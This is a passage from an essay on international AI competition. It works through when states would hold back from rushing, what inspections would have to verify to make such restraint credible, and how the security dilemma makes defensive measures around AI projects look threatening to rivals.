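In the example where rushing does a harm of 3, a country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. The required confidence is the gain from rushing, which is 2, divided by the harm. If the harm were 6, one-third would be enough.

Inspections could supply the missing confidence. Suppose that each country starts out thinking there is an even chance that the other is secretly rushing, and that an honest country always passes inspection. Inspections would then have to catch at least half of all cheats. If each country starts out 80 percent sure that the other is cheating, inspections have to catch at least seven out of eight. When the harm is only 1, inspections cannot produce restraint, because each country would rush even if it was certain that the other was being careful.

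Inspectors would have to confirm that the systems they know about stay within the agreed limits, and that no dangerous systems exist elsewhere. The second is harder because they would have to account for nearly all the computing power that could train or run such a system. They would also have to keep checking, since a developer could retrain a model after they left. And they would have to find violations early enough for the other country to respond, so they might have only months if AI research was speeding up.

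### The security dilemma

A state that tries to make itself safer can make its rivals feel less safe, especially when they cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A bunker that protects an AI project from an unprovoked attack would also protect a bid for dominance. Secrecy that keeps out thieves would also hide an intelligence recursion. Even defences against missiles and cyberattacks can look threatening, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack.

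The lead itself is ambiguous in the same way. Aschenbrenner argued in *the free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that democracies need a healthy lead so that they can be careful during an intelligence explosion. China would see a lead of that size as large enough for conquest too. Restraint can also alarm rivals. Patell and Guest warn that new rules on AI-designed weapons might suggest that the United States expects to have them soon.

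The leader can choose measures that are harder for rivals to misread. Fixing flaws in hospital and power-grid software protects the public without doing much to shield an AI project, and sharing those fixes with rivals would make the purpose clearer. It is harder to show what a hardened data centre is for. If the United States let Chinese inspectors into one, they could confirm that it was running ordinary services, but they would also learn where it was and how to attack it.
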